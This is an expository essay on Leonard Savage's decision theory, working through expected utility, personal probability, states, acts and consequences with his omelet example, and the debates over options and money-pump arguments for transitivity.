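# Savage's theory of decision and what it means to choose with a goal

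## The problem Savage set out to solve

Decision theory is the study of how people choose among options and how they ought to. Economists, statisticians, psychologists, political scientists and philosophers all work on it, but they ask quite different questions. In *Decision Theory*, an introduction for students, Hansson (1994) described their common subject as "goal-directed behaviour in the presence of options".

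Under this description, a person making a decision has several options, chooses among them in a non-random way, and has some standard for calling one outcome better than another. That standard gives the choice its goal, and decision theorists take it as given. Hansson gives the example of a general who wants to win a war. The decision theorist tries to tell him how to win and does not ask whether he should be trying to. Much of the remaining problem concerns uncertainty, since the general may know exactly what he wants and still not know where the enemy is.

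The standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics comes from Leonard J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a book written for statisticians. During the Second World War, Savage worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, where the statistician Abraham Wald was a colleague. He wrote the book mainly at the University of Chicago.

Wald had proposed treating every statistical problem as a decision about what to do. A naval officer comparing two ways of firing shells, for instance, must decide after each round whether to settle on one method or keep firing, and every further round uses up shells and time. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, finds the plan of Savage's book already in the abstract of a 1949 talk. If statisticians are to act, and not only assert things, they need an account of rational action under uncertainty.

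Ordinary logic gives little help with choices made under uncertainty. Savage wanted to extend it with principles for such choices that would be as acceptable as those of logic itself. Others had tried to extend logic by asking how strongly one proposition supports another. He thought this approach was indirect, because people ultimately want a way to decide among courses of action. So he set out to describe the behaviour of a "highly idealized" person who makes no mistakes in logic and has to choose without knowing all the facts. He did not assume that two such people with the same tastes and information would choose alike.

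### Expected utility

The theory leads to a formula much older than the book. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, whose paper Savage reviews at length, imagined a pauper who gets a lottery ticket with an equal chance of winning nothing or 20,000 ducats. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the pauper would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000. He concluded that people weigh what money is worth to them rather than the sum itself.

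The modern version needs a few terms. A state of the world is a description of what the person is uncertain about that leaves out nothing relevant, and exactly one state is true. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person and that the person may care about. An act assigns one consequence to each state. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a state, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1; for Savage it measures how confident the person is that the state is the true one. A utility is a number attached to a consequence, higher for consequences the person likes better, and chosen so that preferences among acts follow the acts' expected utilities. If there are *n* states, the expected utility of an act *f* is

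EU(*f*) = P(*s*₁) · u(*f*(*s*₁)) + P(*s*₂) · u(*f*(*s*₂)) + … + P(*s*ₙ) · u(*f*(*s*ₙ)),

where P(*s*₁) is the probability of the first state, *f*(*s*₁) is the consequence of the act in that state, and u(*f*(*s*₁)) is the utility of that consequence.

Take someone who wonders whether to carry an umbrella, and who gives rain a probability of 0.3. The utilities here are invented for illustration.

| Act | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
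|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry under the umbrella: 7 | dry, with an umbrella to carry: 8 | 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7 |
| Leave it at home | soaked: 0 | dry, with free hands: 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

This person should take the umbrella even though rain is unlikely, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying an umbrella. With the same utilities, the two acts have equal expected utility when the probability of rain is 2/9, or about 0.22. Below that, the person should leave the umbrella at home.

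The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to explain where the 0.3 comes from, where the 7, 8, 0 and 10 come from, and what justifies combining them this way rather than another.

### Why frequencies could not supply the probabilities

Most statisticians of the time had an answer to the first question, but it covered only some cases. They held that probability belongs to events that repeat, such as the tosses of a penny, and that the only evidence for its size comes from watching repetitions. Savage called such views objectivistic, though the more common name is the frequency view. In *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, a lecture given four years after the book, Savage (1958) described the frequency view as holding that only the special uncertainties of gambling apparatus and the like have probabilities, and that statisticians must deal with all others differently.

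Many decisions depend on an event that happens only once. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, give the example of a single horse race, which may already be over as long as the bettor has not heard the result. On the frequency view, the proposition that horse A won has either no probability, or a probability of 1 if A won and 0 if it did not. If it has no probability, the bettor has nothing to put into the formula. If the probability is 1 or 0, the formula gives the utility of what the bet actually pays, which the bettor cannot work out without knowing the result. So the bettor cannot use the formula to find the most promising of several bets, and an investor wondering about the next election has the same problem. Savage took this to reflect a real inadequacy in the frequency view. Its defenders concluded instead that it is not reasonable to calculate which action is the most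 promising in such cases, and that statisticians must meet the need in some other way.

Wald had developed such a way, the minimax rule, which uses no probabilities. For each act and each state, one computes the loss, which is the gap between what the act yields in that state and what the best act would have yielded, and chooses the act whose largest loss is smallest. In the umbrella case, taking the umbrella loses nothing if it rains and 2 if it does not, while leaving it at home loses 7 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The largest losses are 2 and 7, so the rule favours taking the umbrella. It would do so even in a desert in the dry season, because it doesn't use the person's opinion about the weather. If the probability of rain is 0.01, the expected utility is 7.99 for taking the umbrella and 9.9 for leaving it, so expected utility favours leaving it, which seems more sensible.

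Giocoli reports that Savage, in a review of Wald's work, argued that a single person is never so ignorant as to need the minimax rule, because they always have some opinion about the states. Savage saw more use for the rule in groups, whose members hold different opinions and have no reason to let any one opinion prevail.

Savage also argued that the frequency view is circular. Real tosses only approximate the ideal sequence of independent events in the mathematics, and judging how good the approximation is requires the theory of probability. Defenders of the view replied that surveyors are in the same position, since they use geometry to judge how well a pencil mark approximates a point, and trust it because it has worked in their experience. Savage answered that a theorist of probability cannot appeal to experience so freely, because the theory should itself explain learning from experience.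 This complaint matters less for decisions than the first one, because a frequency theorist could answer it completely and still have nothing to tell the bettor.

Savage still did not want to discard the statistics of his day, and he promised to show that the established procedures were on the whole consistent with his own view of probability. In his 1971 preface to the second edition, he admitted that for one procedure after another he had found no such justification. But he thought the first seven chapters, which contain the theory of decision, needed no radical revision. The theory therefore has to be judged apart from the use he first planned for it.

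### What Savage took from others

If frequencies cannot supply probabilities, a person's choices might. The Cambridge philosopher Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 and published after his death, proposed to measure degrees of belief by the odds a person will accept on bets. Someone who thinks 25 dollars is a fair price for a bet that pays 100 dollars if it rains, and nothing otherwise, believes in rain to degree 0.25. A shrewd bettor would name a lower price, so Pawitan and Lee describe a remedy in which the other party hears the price and then decides who buys the bet and who sells it. A bettor who thinks the bet is worth 25 dollars but names 10 then risks having to sell it for 10, and one who names 40 risks having to buy it for 40.

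The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently and presented it in lectures in Paris in 1935, according to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*. A person whose prices of this kind are inconsistent can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a person would pay 30 dollars for a bet that returns 100 dollars if it rains and 80 dollars for a bet that returns 100 dollars if it does not. Someone can sell this person both bets for 110 dollars and pay back 100, so the person loses 10 dollars whatever the weather. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a person avoids every such sure loss if and only if the prices obey the laws of probability for finitely many events. Savage took his view of probability mainly from de Finetti and called it personal probability, since reasonable people with the same evidence may differ about it.

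Savage was less content with using bets in money to measure belief. Such bets measure it correctly only if $100 is worth exactly four times as much to the person as $25, and Bernoulli's pauper shows how far from true that can be. De Finetti's method therefore had to assume either that the stakes are tiny or that every extra dollar is worth the same to the person.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown, in their book on game theory, how to measure what things are worth to a person from his preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. Let the pauper's utility be 0 for winning nothing and 1 for winning 20,000 ducats. If he is indifferent between 9,000 ducats for certain and a lottery that pays 20,000 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, then 9,000 ducats have utility 0.7 for him. His actual ticket has an even chance of winning, so its expected utility is 0.5 and he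 is right to sell. Savage credited nearly all his ideas about utility to von Neumann and Morgenstern. But their method also has a gap, because it requires known probabilities, and the probabilities in a horse race are not given.

Bets thus yield probabilities once utilities are known, and lotteries yield utilities once probabilities are known. Ramsey had already defined both from preferences, and Savage himself wrote that Ramsey's concepts of probability and utility were essentially the same as his own. Pawitan and Lee therefore give Ramsey too little credit when they present Savage as the one who joined the two lines of work by deriving both kinds of number from preferences alone, though they are right about de Finetti. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* explains that Ramsey's procedure begins with a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the person and which the person believes is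 as likely to be true as false. Ramsey uses this proposition like a fair coin to measure how strongly the person prefers some prospects to others, then works out the person's other degrees of belief from those strengths.

Ramsey left a sketch of a representation theorem, which is a proof that preferences satisfying given axioms can be described by a numerical formula. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete". Savage supplied a full list of axioms about preferences among acts and a proof. He reversed Ramsey's order by first deriving probability from preferences among simple bets. He then derived utility by von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument, using the probabilities he had derived in place of given ones.

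Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven axioms chooses as if they had given every event a probability and every consequence a utility, and then picked the available act with the highest expected utility. Such a person need not calculate anything or have any numbers in mind. It is a further question whether choosing in this way is the same as having a goal.

### Two readings of an axiom

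An axiom about preferences can be read empirically, as a prediction of how people, or even animals, will choose, or normatively, as a criterion of consistency that people can use to check their choices. Hansson adds that "normative" in decision theory concerns only what rationality requires, after moral and political questions have been settled elsewhere.

Savage explained the two readings by comparison with logic. As a description of how people think, logic is crude but useful. People usually believe what plainly follows from their other beliefs, and everyone relies on this in dealing with others. But people also make mistakes, and nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. If they did, anyone who accepted the axioms of mathematics could name the ten-thousandth decimal of pi. Logic is mainly valuable for its other use, detecting contradictions among one's beliefs, though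 it does not determine which belief to give up.

Savage wanted his axioms mainly for this second use, "to police my own decisions for consistency" and to let complicated decisions rest on simpler ones. He thought the theory had some value for predicting behavior, within limits, but acknowledged that people often depart from it. Ramsey had moved in a similar direction. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced the psychological reading of his earlier essay with one that treats the laws of probability as a condition of consistency.

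What counts as evidence against an axiom depends on whether the theory is read as empirical or normative. Hansson proposes that a theory fails empirically if there is a decision problem in which most people act against it. For the normative reading, he distinguishes a weak failure, where someone can act against the theory without being irrational, from a strict one, where nobody who follows the theory can be rational. An experiment can establish an empirical failure by counting, but it cannot by itself establish either kind of normative failure, since most people may be making a mistake. Hansson also observes that some decision theorists usually share the convictions of the majority in an experiment, so an empirical failure tends to be accompanied by a normative objection.

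Savage had no proof that would settle such a complaint. He asked his readers to consider how they would react if they caught themselves violating an axiom. He admitted that he could not really refute someone who noticed the violation, felt no discomfort and preferred to follow their own taste. He could only report that he would want to change his own mind in that position.

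## States, consequences and acts

Savage's axioms concern a person's preferences among acts, so he first had to say what an act is. He defined it using two simpler ideas, states of the world and consequences, and explained all three mostly through examples about eggs.

### States and events

Savage calls the object of a person's concern the world. If a person is uncertain whether a particular egg is rotten, the world is the egg, and it has two states, good and rotten. A state only needs to cover what is relevant, so it can leave out the egg's weight and colour. If the person wonders which eggs in a dozen are rotten, the world is the dozen. Each egg may be good or rotten, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 states. Savage's largest example of a world is the entire history of the universe, including its future.

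An event is a set of states, and it obtains if the true state is in the set. "Exactly one egg is rotten" is an event with 12 states, one for each egg. "At least one egg is rotten" has 4,095, every state except the one where all the eggs are good. Whether a statement describes a state or an event depends on the world. If the dozen contains a single brown egg, "the brown egg is rotten" completely describes a world consisting of only that egg. In the world of the dozen, it is an event with 2,048 states, because it leaves open the condition of the other eleven eggs. The smaller world therefore groups the states of the larger one without leaving any out.

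*A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) lists three further requirements. States should exclude one another, they should cover every possibility, and the person's actions should not affect which state is true. The last requirement is easy to break by accident. Suppose a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam takes "I pass" and "I fail" as the two states. The student would rather pass without studying than pass after studying, and likewise for failing. Not studying is then better in both states, so it has the higher expected utility at any probability of passing. This is bad advice because studying changes the chance of passing. The egg example avoids this problem because the egg is already good or rotten before anyone decides where to break it.

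### Consequences and the omelet

Savage suggests calling consequences "states of the person", as opposed to states of the world. They can involve money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others, the will of God, or anything else the person might care about. The theory therefore does not assume that people are selfish.

In Savage's main example, you offer to finish an omelet that your wife has started. The bowl already holds five good eggs, and a sixth lies unbroken beside it. You must either use the sixth egg in the omelet or waste it. Savage considers three acts.

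| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Each act is a row of the table. Formally, an act is a function *f*: S → C, where S is the set of states and C is the set of consequences. If *f* is breaking the egg into the bowl, then *f*(good) is a six-egg omelet, and *f*(rotten) is no omelet and five good eggs destroyed.

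Since an act is only a function from states to consequences, two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act. Breaking the egg with your left hand is the same act as breaking it with your right, unless you care which hand you use. If you do care, the table is incomplete until its consequences include which hand you used.

With two states and six consequences, there are 6² = 36 functions from states to consequences, many more than there are rows in the table. One of them yields a six-egg omelet with no saucer to wash even if the sixth egg is rotten. No cook can do that, so it isn't an option, but it is still an act in Savage's sense.

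### Which act is best

The table alone does not determine which act to choose, because breaking the egg into the bowl is best if the egg is good, and throwing it away is best if it is rotten. To go further we need utilities, and the ones below are invented for illustration.

| Consequence | Utility |
|---|---|
| six-egg omelet | 100 |
| six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash | 95 |
| five-egg omelet | 80 |
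| five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed | 78 |
| five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash | 75 |
| no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the egg is good, so that the probability that it is rotten is 1 − *p*. The expected utilities are

EU(bowl) = 100*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 100*p*

EU(saucer) = 95*p* + 75(1 − *p*) = 75 + 20*p*

EU(throw away) = 78*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 2*p*

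The bowl beats the saucer when 100*p* > 75 + 20*p*, which means 80*p* > 75, or *p* > 0.9375. The saucer beats throwing the egg away when 75 + 20*p* > 80 − 2*p*, which means 22*p* > 5, or *p* > 5/22, about 0.227. So the bowl is best above 0.9375, the saucer is best between 5/22 and 0.9375, and throwing the egg away is best below 5/22, with two acts tied at each boundary.

| Probability that the egg is good | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away | Best act |
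|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 77 | 79.8 | throw away |
| 0.50 | 50 | 85 | 79 | saucer |
| 0.98 | 98 | 94.6 | 78.04 | bowl |

The saucer is never the best act for someone who knows the state of the egg, but it is best over most of the range of probabilities because it protects against the one very bad consequence. Washing it up lowers utility by 5 units whether the egg is good or rotten. If the egg is rotten, using the saucer instead of the bowl also saves an omelet worth 80. The saucer is therefore better than the bowl whenever the chance of a rotten egg is above 5/80, or one in sixteen. A person who hates washing up more would need a higher chance before using the saucer.

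### Not knowing what an act leads to

One objection to the table is that people often do not know what an act would lead to, even in a given state. For example, you might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage replies that this is more uncertainty about the world, so the table needs more states. The egg may be good or rotten, and one rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelet, which makes four states. In each, breaking the egg into the bowl has a definite consequence. Savage thought it obvious that this solution always works, though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial.

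Adding states can change which act is best. Suppose *p* is 0.9. In the two-state table, the saucer has the higher expected utility, 93 to the bowl's 90. Now suppose you think a rotten egg is equally likely to be harmless or to spoil the omelet, and that a harmless one gives you a six-egg omelet worth 100. The expected utility of the bowl rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95, while the saucer stays at 93, so the bowl is now the better choice. Someone who saw you use the bowl but had only the two-state table in mind might conclude that you had made a mistake. Schipper argues that researchers face this problem whenever they test a theory of decision, because people's choices do not reveal which states they had in mind.

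Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, proposes a more systematic way to find the states. He uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's definition, under which anyone who knew the true state would know the consequence of every action. Savage starts with states and defines acts in terms of them, whereas Karni starts with the available actions and their possible consequences, and defines a state as a list of what every action would lead to. This produces four states in the omelet problem.

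| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | six-egg omelet | six-egg omelet | no omelet | no omelet |
| Saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer | five-egg omelet, saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer | five-egg omelet, saucer |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet | five-egg omelet | five-egg omelet | five-egg omelet |

States 1 and 4 are Savage's good and rotten. In states 2 and 3 the two ways of inspecting the egg give opposite results, which can happen if inspection is fallible. In state 2, for example, the person looks at the egg in the saucer and rejects it, though it would have been fine in the bowl. Karni objects that Savage's table rules out such states in advance, when the person making the decision should judge whether they are possible. This matters when an economist draws up the table for somebody else, but less for Savage's main purpose of checking his own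 decisions, because then the same person draws up the table and makes the choice.

Karni's method also fixes the exam example. The student's states become "I pass either way", "I pass only if I study", "I pass only if I don't study" and "I fail either way". Studying does not affect which of these is true. A student who assigns a high enough probability to "I pass only if I study" will study.

But his states have drawbacks. A patient who has surgery at one hospital never learns how the same surgery would have gone at another, so nobody can fully discover which state was true. Some functions from states to consequences also make no sense. Schipper considers a choice between owning and not owning a firm, where each action may bring $100 or $0. This gives four states and 2⁴ = 16 functions from states to payoffs. Twelve of these conflict with the states, because they assign $100 to the state in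 which neither action brings $100, or $0 to the state in which both do. No such conflicts appear with Savage's states, because describing an egg as rotten leaves out what anyone does with it. Schipper thinks the conflicts are still there and that Savage's way of describing states hides them.

Karni and Savage also disagree about what can count as a consequence. In Karni's table, throwing the egg away always leads to a five-egg omelet. He drops Savage's distinction between wasting a good egg and wasting a rotten one, because a person who throws the egg away unopened cannot tell which it was. If the outcome has utility 80 in either case, breaking the egg into the saucer is better than throwing it away only when *p* is above 0.25, a slightly higher threshold than before. Karni wants consequences to be observable partly so that people can settle bets on them. Savage's definition seems better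 for describing what a person wants, since people can care about things they will never find out, such as whether they wasted a good egg.

### A whole plan as one act

Another worry is that one decision can lead to another. If the egg is rotten and ruins the omelet, you have to decide what to have for breakfast instead, and the table does not include that decision. Savage includes the later decision in the act. He splits "break into bowl" into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" and "break into bowl, and in case of disaster take the family to a restaurant". Each act is a complete plan, so choosing one counts as a single decision.

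The fallback can affect the first step. If breakfast at a restaurant after the disaster has utility 40, using the bowl has expected utility 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 60*p*. This is higher than the saucer's expected utility when 40*p* > 35, or *p* > 0.875. A person with *p* = 0.9 should therefore use the bowl if there is a restaurant nearby, and the saucer if the fallback has utility 0.

Breaking the egg into the saucer was already a plan, because the table assumes that you will then look at the egg, add it if it is good and discard it if it is rotten. Savage's table leaves out the three other plans that begin with the saucer, which are to always add the egg, to always discard it, and to discard it only if it is good. None of them is worth considering. Always adding the egg, for instance, has the same results as using the bowl, except that there is also a saucer to wash.

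Savage took this view of plans partly from statistics. He complained that most experimenters asked statisticians what to conclude only after collecting their data, whereas statisticians thought it better to choose the design of an experiment and the method of analysis together. For similar technicalities, he referred readers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on games, where a player's strategy specifies what to do at every point the game might reach. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes, fits a game into Savage's scheme as follows: the states are the strategies the other players might choose, the acts are the player's own strategies, and the consequence is the resulting combination of strategies. If the player thinks the others will play differently in the rain, the states must also include the weather.

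Acts in Savage's scheme are timeless because each is a plan that covers every contingency, so the person decides only once. A plan can include waiting for more information, but it must specify in advance how to respond to each possible finding.

### Two proverbs

Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposing one with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". By looking he meant planning ahead, as in drawing up the table for the omelet problem. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, use the same proverb for a different claim, that it is always rational to gather reliable information before deciding if it costs nothing. Breaking the egg into the saucer is looking in their sense.

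If people followed Savage's proverb completely, each of them would have to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, down to the smallest detail, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", and the principle "preposterous" if carried to extremes, because the task is far beyond what a human being can do, not because people might later regret their choice. He added that nobody can plan a picnic or play chess this way, even after cutting the states and acts down as far as is reasonable.

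The number of possible plans grows quickly in chess. White has 20 possible first moves, Black has 20 possible replies to each, and White then has at least 19 moves to choose from. A plan for White's first two moves must give a second move for each of Black's 20 replies, so there are at least 19²⁰ plans for each first move, which is more than 10²⁵.

Savage nevertheless built his theory on "look before you leap", because he thought "cross that bridge when you come to it" depends on it. Following the second proverb means simplifying a problem by ignoring most of the world, but you still compare acts across all the states in the small world that remains. The omelet table, for example, leaves out the rest of the day. Savage could not give precise rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice took judgment and experience.

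Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, sharpens the distinction by calling a world small if you can always look before you leap, and large if you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he uses Savage's harsh words to argue that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds, and that economists who apply it everywhere ignore his warning. Savage's son reads the remark about picnics and chess in much the same way in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

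Binmore is right that Savage did not think anyone could apply the theory to everything at once, but his explanation of why goes beyond the passage. He connects the words "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" with a process in which people adjust their snap judgments until they are consistent, whereas Savage complains there only about the size of the task. Binmore also says that a game is a small world almost by definition, which is hard to reconcile with Savage's remark about chess. For Savage, clear rules do not make a problem small enough, so a chess player has to simplify further, perhaps by comparing a few moves and guessing how good the resulting positions are.

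### What happens to the goal

In the last section, Hansson's general wanted to win a war. Savage's scheme includes states, such as where the enemy is, and consequences, such as winning with heavy losses or agreeing to a truce. It has no separate entry for the general's goal, which enters only through how he ranks the consequences. Wanting to win the war does not determine that ranking, since it leaves open whether a truce today is better than winning but losing half the army. In Savage's scheme, the ranking has to settle such questions, so it includes more than most people mean by a goal.

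Johanna Thoma notes in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that if utilities express a person's ends, maximising expected utility looks like a natural way of taking the means to those ends. In Savage's scheme, the means matter only for their consequences. Effort, for example, is counted only as part of a consequence, such as the saucer to wash in the omelet table. Two people who break the egg into the bowl, one out of generosity and the other out of laziness, perform the same act if it has the same consequences for them in every state.

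Savage's scheme has no separate place for intentions either. In ordinary life, a person who plans to discard a rotten egg has to keep to the plan until the time comes. In the scheme, the person chooses the whole plan at once, so the scheme does not describe a later moment when they could keep to the plan or give it up.

Savage's scheme can represent a target through utilities, though it has no separate element for one. If you care only about getting a six-egg omelet, the two consequences with six eggs get utility 1 and the other four get 0. The bowl and the saucer then both have expected utility *p*, the probability of hitting the target. You would be indifferent between them, even though using the bowl risks ruining five good eggs.

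Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) show in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* that something similar works for less extreme utilities if the person is unsure what the target is. Dividing each omelet utility by 100 gives a number that can be read as the probability that the consequence would be good enough. A six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash has a 0.95 chance of meeting the target, and a five-egg omelet has a 0.8 chance. As long as the target is independent of the state of the egg, the act with the highest expected utility is also the act most likely to meet the target. Bordley and LiCalzi prove that this holds for anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms. We therefore cannot tell from such a person's choices whether they are aiming at an uncertain target or weighing how much they like each consequence.

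## Options, preference and the first axiom

The utilities in the omelet example were invented. Savage wanted to derive such numbers from a person's preferences among acts, so he first had to explain what a preference is and when preferences are consistent.

### Preference as choice

Savage says that, loosely speaking, a person prefers *f* to *g* if they would choose *f* when they had to choose between only those two acts. If you would use the saucer when the only alternative is the bowl, you prefer the saucer to the bowl.

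As Savage points out, this test cannot detect indifference. A person who doesn't care which act they get still has to pick one, so their choice doesn't show a preference. He suggests adding a small bonus to one of the acts in every state. If you are indifferent between the bowl and the saucer, an extra cent for using either one should make you use it. Savage does not find this fully satisfactory, because the tester has to know already what counts as a small bonus, and a bonus of one cent could hide a preference worth half a cent.

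Savage wanted decisions, at least in principle, to determine what a person prefers, so he especially objected to the simpler method of asking people whether they have a preference or are picking at random. As a compromise, he accepted asking people what they would do in a given situation instead of how they feel about it. He thought this method was the right one for people checking their own decisions for consistency.

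Actual choices reveal only part of a person's ranking. Savage imagines a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If he can choose only one, he takes the swim, and his choice doesn't show whether he prefers the shower to the beer. Offering him the other two afterwards doesn't help, because he would then be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer.

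Savage credits his colleague W. Allen Wallis with a solution. The man ranks the swim, the shower and the beer, someone draws two of the three at random, and he gets whichever he ranked higher. If he ranks them honestly, he gets the swim with probability 2/3 and the shower with probability 1/3. If he puts the beer above the shower, he still gets the swim with probability 2/3, but otherwise he gets the beer, which he likes less than the shower. So he does best by ranking honestly, and a single choice among the six possible rankings reveals his whole order of preference. The device fails if he thinks one of the draws is virtually impossible, or if the draw itself affects what he wants.

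### The first axiom

Savage's first axiom, P1, is about the relation "is not preferred to". If we write *f* ≼ *g* for "*f* is not preferred to *g*", P1 requires two things:

1. Completeness: for any acts *f* and *g*, either *f* ≼ *g* or *g* ≼ *f*, and possibly both.
2. Transitivity: if *f* ≼ *g* and *g* ≼ *h*, then *f* ≼ *h*.

If both *f* ≼ *g* and *g* ≼ *f* hold, the person is indifferent between the two acts. If only *f* ≼ *g* holds, the person prefers *g*. Savage thought the first requirement followed from the meaning of preference, since nobody can choose each of two acts over the other.

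P1 implies that every finite menu has at least one act to which no other is preferred. A person can find one by comparing any two acts, keeping one that is not worse, comparing it with a third, and so on through the menu. In the omelet example, if the egg is equally likely to be good or rotten, throwing it away beats using the bowl, and using the saucer beats throwing it away. There is no need to compare the saucer with the bowl, because transitivity guarantees that the saucer is not worse. A menu of *n* acts takes *n* − 1 comparisons. Savage interprets his theory as implying that the person will choose such an act.

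An infinite menu may have no best act. Savage asks which income you would choose if you could have any income below $100,000 a year and amounts did not have to be in whole pennies. If you prefer more money to less, any income you name is worse than the one halfway between it and $100,000. For example, $99,999 is worse than $99,999.50. Your preferences satisfy P1, but the menu has no highest income and therefore no best one. If incomes had to be in whole pennies, $99,999.99 would be the best.

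### Which acts are options

P1 requires a person to rank all acts, including those not on the menu. The omelet menu has three acts, which make three pairs. But the 36 possible acts make 630 pairs, and P1 requires a preference or indifference for each. Most of these acts are imaginary, but Savage needs them because his later axioms compare acts that differ in precise ways, and a real menu rarely includes the right ones.

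Savage does not explain which of the 36 acts belong on the menu. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects the natural answer that the options are whatever the person can do, using the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast creek. She can ford it, and crossing is the best thing she can do, but she seriously doubts that she can.

Suppose that getting across has utility 10 for Jane, turning back has utility 4, and being swept away has utility −100. She assigns a probability of 0.7 to being able to cross. If "ford the creek" is an option, its utility is 10, because fording a creek means getting across, so she should choose it. But she can choose only whether to try, and trying has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23. This is less than 4, so she should turn back. In Savage's terms, "ford the creek" is an imaginary act, like making a six-egg omelet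 with a rotten egg, because it gets her across even in the state where the water is too strong for her.

Hedden concludes that an option must meet three conditions. The person must be able to do it, they must believe they can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Without the third condition, he argues, people could not work out what they ought to do from what they believe and want. He thinks only decisions meet all three, so a person's options are the decisions they can make at the time. Jane can decide to ford the creek, decide to look for an easier crossing, or decide to turn back.

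The first and third conditions conflict. Koon (2020) points out in *Options Must Be External* that any of us could have a double with exactly the same beliefs and desires who is about to be killed by an unseen bus. The double has no time to decide, and so has no options by the first condition. The third condition then implies that we have none either. Koon gives up the third condition and accepts that our options depend partly on facts outside our minds. This seems right, since the alternative, that people can have options they are unable to take, is much harder to believe.

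Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, broadly agrees with Hedden but finds ordinary descriptions of decisions too coarse. In an example he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a marksman aiming at a distant target controls his rifle so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of positions of his joints. The description "decide to shoot at the target" fits all of them, and the marksman could not describe any one exactly.

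Schwarz therefore gives each available decision an arbitrary label and lets the person learn from experience what tends to follow it. He compares the person to a robot with a motor command for moving left. The robot might assign a probability of 0.8 to moving left after the command and 0.2 to staying put, then lower the 0.8 when it detects a slippery floor.

This suggests a way to find the options in Savage's scheme. For each decision a person can make, we ask what it would lead to in each state. The resulting functions are the options. Schwarz considers someone about to eat a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. The option is the function that yields a pleasant snack in the first state and poisoning in the second. "Eat a blueberry" is not an option, even if the berry is a blueberry. Similarly, Hansson's general does not have the option of winning the battle. He can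 order an attack, which wins the battle in some states and loses it in others.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Savage defended transitivity mainly by appealing to his own reaction. When he noticed that he preferred *f* to *g*, *g* to *h*, and *h* to *f*, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did when he found a contradiction among his beliefs. He found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences, and found that at least one was no longer a preference when he compared them side by side. He admitted that this defence has no force against someone who feels no such discomfort.

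The money pump is an argument meant to persuade such a person. Suppose you prefer blueberry pie to cherry, apple to blueberry, and cherry to apple, and would pay at least 10 cents for each improvement. You start with a cherry pie. You pay 10 cents to swap it for a blueberry pie, 10 cents to swap that for an apple pie, and 10 cents to swap that for a cherry pie. You now have a cherry pie again and 30 cents less.

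One reply is that a person who foresees this will refuse the first trade. If a refusal ends the trading, they can do even better by reasoning backwards. They know they would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave them 30 cents poorer with a cherry pie. So they plan to accept the first trade and refuse the second, which gives them a blueberry pie for 10 cents. They prefer this to the cherry pie they started with, so nobody has exploited them.

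Hedden describes a version by the philosopher Tom Dougherty that rules out this escape. You start with one pie of each kind, and you receive all three offers whatever you do.

| Trade | You give | You get | Pies you then have | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cherry and 10 cents | blueberry | apple, two blueberry | 10 cents |
| 2 | blueberry and 10 cents | apple | two apple, blueberry | 20 cents |
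| 3 | apple and 10 cents | cherry | apple, blueberry, cherry | 30 cents |

Foreseeing the offers does not help, because each trade replaces a pie with one you like better, whatever you do about the other offers. This assumes that your taste for one pie does not depend on which others you have.

Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes another pump, which works even on people who reason backwards. But backward reasoning assumes that people would still act rationally after a move that only an irrational person would have made. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find this implausible and offer a pump in which the recommended move always ends the trading at once.

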